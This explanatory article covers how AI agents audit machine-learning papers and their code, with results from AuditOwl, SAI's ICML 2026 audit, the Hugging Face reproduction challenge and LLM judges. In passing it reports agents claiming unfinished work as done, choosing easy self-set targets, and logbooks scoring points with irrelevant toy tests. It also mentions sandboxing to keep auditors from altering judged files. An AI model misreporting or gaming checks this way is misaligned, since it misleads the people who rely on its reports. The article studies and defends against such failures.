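The place to report a fault in the code is the repository's issue thread, where other users can run the example that shows it. An OpenReview comment is better for an unfair comparison or a wrong claim because it appears beside the paper. Such comments can't force a correction. Schaeffer and colleagues report that after one public objection to an ICLR 2025 submission, the area chair rejected the paper, but someone more senior overruled the decision and the conference gave the paper a special distinction.

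Criticism on social media reaches the most people but usually includes the least evidence. In May, Dettmers (2026), a well-known quantization researcher, posted that he and others couldn't replicate TurboQuant and that its performance was "not great" anyway. The post didn't give a version, a setting or a score, so neither side could learn much from it. Kurtić, Goin and Marques took a more useful approach in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. They noted that most earlier results came from small models and short texts, and ran their own tests on four models.

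Campaigns can make a dispute worse, as when the Tree of Thoughts authors asked people to remove their stars from a rival repository. Useful findings can also get lost. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found a badly tuned baseline behind a claimed improvement in training but documented it only on Twitter, because a paper about it wouldn't have earned any credit. They also cite a paper on representing documents as vectors, with nearly 14,000 citations, whose second author has said publicly that the first author's results weren't reproducible. Readers have to piece together comments from several websites to learn this. Critics who want attention on social media can post a link to the issue thread or OpenReview comment, where the evidence and the authors' reply stay together.

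## Can AI agents check research code?

Checking the code behind a paper takes a person hours, which is largely why reviewers seldom do it. Coding agents can now do much of this work, and in 2026 people used them to audit thousands of machine-learning papers. Agents are good at finding specific places where the code differs from what the paper describes. Their overall verdicts are less reliable, mainly because they often can't run an experiment at full size, and because summaries tend to group experiments that failed with those that nobody ran.

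### How an agent audit works

The agent starts with the paper, the repository and usually a computer on which it can run programs. A full audit has six steps:

1. *Extract the claims.* The agent lists statements that a test could confirm or contradict, such as "the method answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly".
2. *Find the code.* For each claim, it searches for the files and settings that should produce the number.
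3. *Build the environment.* It installs the libraries and downloads the data and weights, guessing at missing version numbers where it has to.
4. *Run the experiment.* It usually tries a tiny version first, to catch crashes cheaply.
5. *Compare the numbers.* It checks the new result against the published one, within a tolerance.
6. *Challenge each finding.* A second agent, or a second pass by the same one, looks for reasons why the finding might be wrong.

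In the invented example of a program that answers questions about rental contracts, an agent comparing the paper with the code should notice that the paper describes one rereading while the code allows up to five. In the second pass, the agent would search the appendix and the README for a mention of the extra rereadings. If it found one, it would drop the finding and not send it to the authors.

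Some audits involve reading the files but running little or none of the code. Reading takes far fewer resources and can expose a data leak or a missing script, but it can't establish what score the program gets.

Language models sometimes report finishing work they haven't done, so a good audit relies on saved evidence instead of the agent's summary. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a run counts as complete only if the working folder contains evidence for every claim on the list, whatever the agent's last message says. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for agents, has them run experiments through a tool that automatically records the exact command, the output and the time taken. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system in which some agents do research and others audit it, starts each test of an auditor in a fresh, read-only environment with no internet access and no memory of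 earlier sessions. This prevents the auditor from changing the files it is judging or looking up somebody else's answer.

### AuditOwl: comparing papers with their code

AuditOwl provides the best evidence that agents find real faults. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes its use on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers. AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of them and raised 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper. It rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved missing code or a mismatch between the code and the paper's description, but others were bugs or serious methodological problems.

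Each finding cites a place in the paper and a place in the code. For about half of them, the agent also wrote a small program to test the finding. For example, if a paper says its training and test sets don't overlap, a few lines of code can count the items that appear in both.

Eleven machine-learning researchers then evaluated 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged 2 incorrect (1.7%) and another 10 trivial. If the same rates held for all 609 findings, about 10 would be incorrect and 50 trivial. With only two errors in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Even then, the findings would save a reviewer time, because seven findings with line numbers are much quicker to check than an unfamiliar repository.

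For just 8% of the NeurIPS papers, AuditOwl located the code behind every result it traced. This figure measures how complete the code releases are, and most are poor by that standard. It does not mean that the other 92% of papers are wrong. A paper with 20 correct results falls outside the 8% if one plotting script is missing. Finding the code for a result also does not mean that the code produces the published number.

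This kind of audit may be more useful to authors than to reviewers, because authors can run it before submitting and already know whether a reported mismatch is a mistake in the code or an omission from the paper.

### Faults that agents miss

The researchers who evaluated AuditOwl saw only the faults it had reported, so they measured its precision (the share of reported faults that are real) but could not measure its recall (the share of real faults that it reports). An auditor can have excellent precision by reporting only the most obvious faults.

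Measuring recall requires papers with known faults. SciCoQA is a set of discrepancies between papers and their code, 92 of which come from real papers. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford talk, the best model found 43 of those 92 (46.7%). An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

A second test used ReproRepo, the collection of problems that GitHub users had reported. Li and colleagues gave agents the papers and repositories, but did not let them run the code, and compared the agents' findings with the users' reports. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, found at least one problem related to a reported one for about 90% of the papers tested.

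The standard for this result is lower than for the 46.7%. ReproRepo has an average of 6.6 reported problems per paper, and an agent needed to find something related to only one of them. The agents were also better at identifying the general area of a fault than its exact location, so a maintainer might read that "the data loading may be wrong" and still have to find the faulty line.

### SAI's audit of the top ICML papers

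In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers that ICML had chosen that year for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims.

Press reports give the same main counts but different totals. 机器之心 (Machine Heart)'s *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, confirming more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in 8. 程 (2026), in the QbitAI article *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and 8 but out of 92 papers, the number with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is 7.6% with the first total and 8.7% with the second. More importantly, the QbitAI article describes the other 58 papers as impossible to reproduce,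 when they only scored 40% or less. A paper can score 40% when two of its five claims hold up and nobody has tested the other three.

The median score was between 28% and 30% whether SAI required papers to have at least one, three or five checkable claims. The median rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or had lacked the hardware to run.

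How experiments that an agent can't run are treated matters a great deal. Suppose an agent checks a paper with ten claims, confirms three, gets a different result for two, and can't run the experiments behind the other five.

| Treatment of the five unrun claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 out of 10, or 30% |
| Leave them out | 3 out of 5, or 60% |
| Assume they would all have succeeded | 8 out of 10, or 80% |

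The evidence is the same in all three rows. Leaving out untested claims is usually fairest, but it can also mislead, because the experiments that cost too much to run may be more or less reliable than the cheaper ones. An audit should report how many of each paper's claims were confirmed, contradicted or not tested.

Even the higher medians are disappointing for papers from the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI found broken dependencies, missing files, unclear instructions and results that didn't match. Four papers relied on models that their owners have since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

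Money also limits what anyone can run, because an agent makes the labour cheap but doesn't reduce the cost of the processors. SAI estimated that the median cost of completely re-running a paper would be about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate was over $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

Some of the most convincing findings took little compute. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters. In the released checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained model, the figure was 6.31%, about eight times as high. Anyone with the file can count the parameters in minutes, and the result doesn't depend on a random seed or an error tolerance. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither the judge nor a script for calculating the scores.

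### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site where people discuss research papers, ran a public challenge from 15 July to 2 August 2026 to check ICML papers with AI agents. Participants chose a paper, had their own agent test its main claims, and published a logbook with the commands, results and simplifications. If a paper had no usable code, the agent had to write its own version.

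Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Hugging Face's account of the results, reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and at least one as falsified or contested in 23%. The judge accepted a full reproduction for 266 papers (12%), and independent teams got conflicting results for 242.

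The 51% is easy to overrate, because one verified claim is enough to count. Suppose each paper has five claims and each claim has only a 13% chance of being verified, independently of the others:

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%

If the agents had verified only about one claim in eight, half of the papers would still have at least one verified claim. The 23% figure has the same weakness in the other direction, since one disputed claim out of five puts a paper in that group.

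The individual findings are more valuable than the percentages. Confirmed problems include a faulty theorem about robustness and a program that trained with a different loss function from the one in the paper's theory. In another case, filler tokens added to make texts the same length had distorted an evaluation. Some experiments had stopped too early to reach cases that contradicted the paper. After the organisers contacted them, authors confirmed several findings and began corrections. However, reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

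### Toy experiments and substituted models

The scoring rules influenced what participants did. Under the rules Hugging Face (2026) published, a claim earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy" test at reduced scale, and none otherwise. Scoring reproduction and falsification equally was sensible because it gave participants no reason to prefer either result. But awarding a point for toy tests let participants score with very little work.

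A small test provides evidence about a claim only if it keeps the part of the experiment that the claim depends on, so a test on an unrelated task provides none. To check whether a new optimizer beats AdamW, someone might train a smaller model with both. The result would be some evidence, but it may not hold at full size. Muon's lead, for instance, shrinks as models get larger.

JIghomena's logbook in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* covers a paper on detecting deception inside language models during training. The experiment gave five mathematics problems to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which got two right. It involved no training and no test for deception, yet the logbook includes an estimate that it had earned two points for toy-scale results.

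The same template appears in logbooks for other papers. One *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* logbook covers a paper on a training method. In its test, a model is given ten questions, and the logbook records whether a second attempt solves any that the first missed. The stated justification is that most ICML papers about language models claim better accuracy, reasoning or efficiency, so the test can stand in for their experiments. A logbook for a third paper repeats this justification word for word and includes an estimate of four points. The estimates are the participant's own, not the judge's verdicts. But anyone who counts logbooks as reproduction attempts will include these, and a reader who sees only "no improvement" next to a paper's title may think the method failed.

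Participants could also swap the paper's language model for a similar one without losing points, as long as the model wasn't the paper's contribution and they recorded the change. The rule is practical because commercial models can be expensive and some disappear. Success with a different model is stronger evidence for a method than a re-run, because it shows that the gain doesn't depend on the original model. If the method fails after a substitution, the published score may still be correct for the original model, so the failure should count at most as a limit on the method's usefulness, not as a falsification of the score.

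Some falsifications involved no experiment. *Falsification logbook* marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables. One claim was that accuracy on a type of task falls by 45% as the problems get more complex, but the table shows a fall of 26 percentage points, or 35%. The error is real and the paper should correct it, but accuracy still falls a lot, so the claim's main point holds. The participant never queried a model, so the logbook provides no evidence about whether the numbers in the table are right.

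### Automated judges

The 6,816 logbooks were too many for people to read in time to run a leaderboard, so the organisers used a language model as the judge and checked the prizewinners themselves. Only participants competing for one of the two special prizes had to publish their agents' full session records, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, posted about the result on Hugging Face, and another user replied with a reconstruction of the scores from public data. It gives these figures for the top two:

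| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 |

The challenge lasted 19 days, so each of them averaged about 19 logbooks a day. The judge still gave a full verdict, either verified or falsified, on 98% of their claims. This pace is possible because many claims are mathematical statements or sums that a program can test in seconds. But no one can read 19 machine-learning papers a day carefully enough to notice that an agent has tested the wrong thing.

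The reconstruction also found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. More than half of ProCreations's falsifications (142 of 267) were for claims that another agent's logbook had apparently verified. For example, one paper's theory covered values of a setting up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested 2/3 itself, in 60 cases, and found that the claim failed there. Another participant's agent tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, and also saw a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge, a language model called GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks.

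Each verdict fits the evidence in its own logbook. But a claim about a whole range is false if it fails at one point, even if it holds at a hundred others. If ProCreations's calculation is right, the paper's claim needs correcting, and the other logbook records only a partial check. Someone who used the verdicts to judge papers would have to check for this problem in each of the 405 claims.

The organisers could catch many of these conflicts automatically. When two logbooks disagree on the same claim, a program could give both to a fresh agent and ask for the smallest experiment that would settle the disagreement. A person would then only have to check that experiment. The organisers could also plant logbooks with known faults, such as an irrelevant test, and count how many the judge accepts.

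### Review of the paper alone

Many automated checkers read only the paper, which takes much less work because there is nothing to install. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that searches for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and text that contradicts a table, and ignores matters of judgement such as novelty. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and agreed with 83.2% of them. The team then ran it on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR.

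The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, a figure that the QbitAI article put in its headline as the share of top journals with problems. However, a flag is not a confirmed error, and most of the errors don't threaten the conclusions. According to the article, 54% of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas, and about 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers had a mistake serious enough to affect how readers interpret the results. The checker flagged 4.7 mistakes per paper on average and missed about 40% of the real ones. If those rates apply throughout, an average paper has:

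4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6 ≈ 6.5 objective mistakes

That estimate is rough, but it suggests that small mistakes are normal in published papers.

A checker that sees only the paper can't catch mistakes the paper doesn't reveal. It would have accepted the claim about training 0.77% of the parameters, because the number is believable and the contradiction is in the released weights. It would also miss an undisclosed data leak or a results table that no program produced. These limits matter more as AI systems write more papers, since a language model can write a consistent, confident description of an experiment that never took place.

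In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported that Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories had tested nine research agents. The agents wrote 135 papers, and the researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them (84%). Only three agents produced any paper without such a defect, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set. The article notes that checking only the final manuscript has limits.

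Giving the checker the code and results doesn't help if they are incomplete. *Beyond the Text* (2026) set out to compare agent-written reports with the programs behind them, starting from 188 repositories that research agents had produced. It had to exclude 92 (49%): 3 lacked the report, 10 lacked the source code, and 79 depended on data or trained weights that weren't available. An agent can easily save every file and command, so people who run research agents have little excuse for such gaps.

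AI checkers that can see the code also make mistakes. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, published audits of its submissions by Anthropic's Claude Code. One of these, *Code Audit Report* (2025), examines a system that writes fake research papers to test AI reviewers. The auditor correctly objected that the submission contained no experimental results, only a pointer to another site. But it also flagged the model names "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" as a warning sign, saying that OpenAI's public service had no such models. OpenAI had released all four by the date of the audit, 14 October 2025. The auditor probably relied on training data from before their release. The report's overall rating was "high risk", and a reader who didn't follow AI news could easily have taken the model names as evidence of fraud.

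A second pass would catch this mistake only if it could look up the current list of models. The same model, with the same outdated knowledge, would probably repeat it. Cutting an auditor off from the internet, as the tests of *DiscoveryAgent* do, prevents some kinds of cheating but makes errors like this one more likely. One compromise is to let the auditor search a fixed, dated collection of documentation.

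### Do audit agents help human reviewers?

An audit agent is useful to a conference only if reviewers find more real errors with it than without it. *DiscoveryAgent* tested this by introducing errors into a paper its agents had written and recruiting eight people to find them. All eight received the paper and the code, and four also received saved checkpoints from the research process and audit agents that could answer questions about the checkpoints.

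The experiment is too small to measure the benefit well. There are 70 ways to divide eight reviewers into two groups of four, so even the clearest possible result, with everyone who had an audit agent doing better than everyone who didn't, would happen by luck one time in 70. A single weak reviewer in the audit group could make the result unconvincing.

The comparison also favors the audit agents, because the group without them could not use any AI tools, only ordinary functions such as keyword search. Most reviewers who want to check code can now use their own coding agent. A fairer baseline would give both groups the same general-purpose agent and only one group the audit system and saved checkpoints, because otherwise any advantage might come simply from having an AI model.

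### An audit in which authors can reply

Agents often misread a repository in ways that its authors could clear up in a sentence. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit that gave authors a chance to correct these misreadings. It covered 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables) from 36 papers. One agent, running on GPT-5.5, checked each result, and another verified its work. A person had to approve each problem before the system posted it as an issue on GitHub.

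People also judged whether the figures matched, because agents are less reliable at comparing two plots than two numbers. They found a good match for every plot from a successful run that hadn't hit the budget limit. The agents spent a total of 6.34 hours running commands, or about 11 minutes per paper. The manual tests by Muttakin and colleagues took 6.5 hours per package. The two studies ran different experiments, so these times don't show how much faster agents are, but 11 minutes is short enough that a conference could consider auditing every paper whose experiments are small.

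The audit led to 20 issues on ten papers. A newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, later reassessed the issues and recommended closing 15. An author can resolve an issue by fixing the code or by explaining why nothing is wrong, so the 15 were not necessarily false alarms. The public thread preserves either answer for later users.

The organisers also tested whether authors' declarations influence the agent. They repeated the audit of 39 results from the ten papers, three times with the authors' checklists and three times without. The declarations affected what the agent investigated and whether it concluded that the authors needed to act. This can save time, for example if the authors declare that some data are confidential. But a false declaration could lead the agent away from a real fault, so a careful audit would include at least one run without the checklist.

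Larger conferences have so far used AI mostly to read papers and reviews. The Stanford talk lists an AI review for each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, and AI feedback on 20,000 human reviews at ICLR 2025. According to the talk, no major venue has yet managed to have agents run experiments at scale.

### How well agents can reproduce papers

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence that the result is wrong if the agent couldn't have reproduced a correct one. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, measured this ability by giving agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 to reproduce, writing all the code themselves. The papers' authors helped the team divide the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, such as implementing one formula or running one experiment. The best model scored 21%. People who had or were studying for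 doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% on a subset of the papers.

Grading was itself too much work for people. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, matched human graders 83% of the time and cost $66 per paper instead of thousands of dollars. Each paper gets about 400 marks, so many of the judge's random errors cancel out in the average. They don't cancel out when a judge gives one verdict on one claim, as in the ICML challenge. A judge that is consistently too lenient will also inflate the average, regardless of the number of marks.

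Those scores are more than a year and a half old, and agents have improved a lot since then. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent tried to replicate each of four scientific machine-learning papers three times. All twelve attempts passed the final check, and the agent matched all 158 targets it had set itself. However, it divided the same paper into different targets on different attempts, and some attempts came closer to the published numbers than others. An agent that chooses its own targets may choose easy ones, so an auditor should decide which claims to check before the agent starts.

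Running an author's code is much easier than rewriting it. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can run the code from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. Its makers explain in *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* that they first reproduced every paper by hand. They took the papers from Code Ocean, which packages code with its software environment. A failure is therefore almost certainly the agent's fault. Using papers already known to be reproducible also makes CORE-Bench easier than auditing an ordinary GitHub repository, where nobody knows beforehand whether the result can be reproduced.

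In the ReproBridge experiment, agents using the original code failed to reproduce about 24% of the scores that people had already reproduced. Repaired code and better instructions prevented most of these failures, so an agent's failure on an ordinary repository may reflect poor documentation rather than a wrong result.

An auditor can measure this error rate for any new project by including a few papers that people have already reproduced. Suppose the agent fails on 24% of these and on 40% of the papers under review. At least some of the failures in the second group are probably the agent's own, so the auditor would be wrong to report that 40% of the papers can't be reproduced. SAI and the ICML challenge both tested papers of unknown quality with agents of uncertain skill, so their lists of specific, checkable faults are better evidence than their overall scores.
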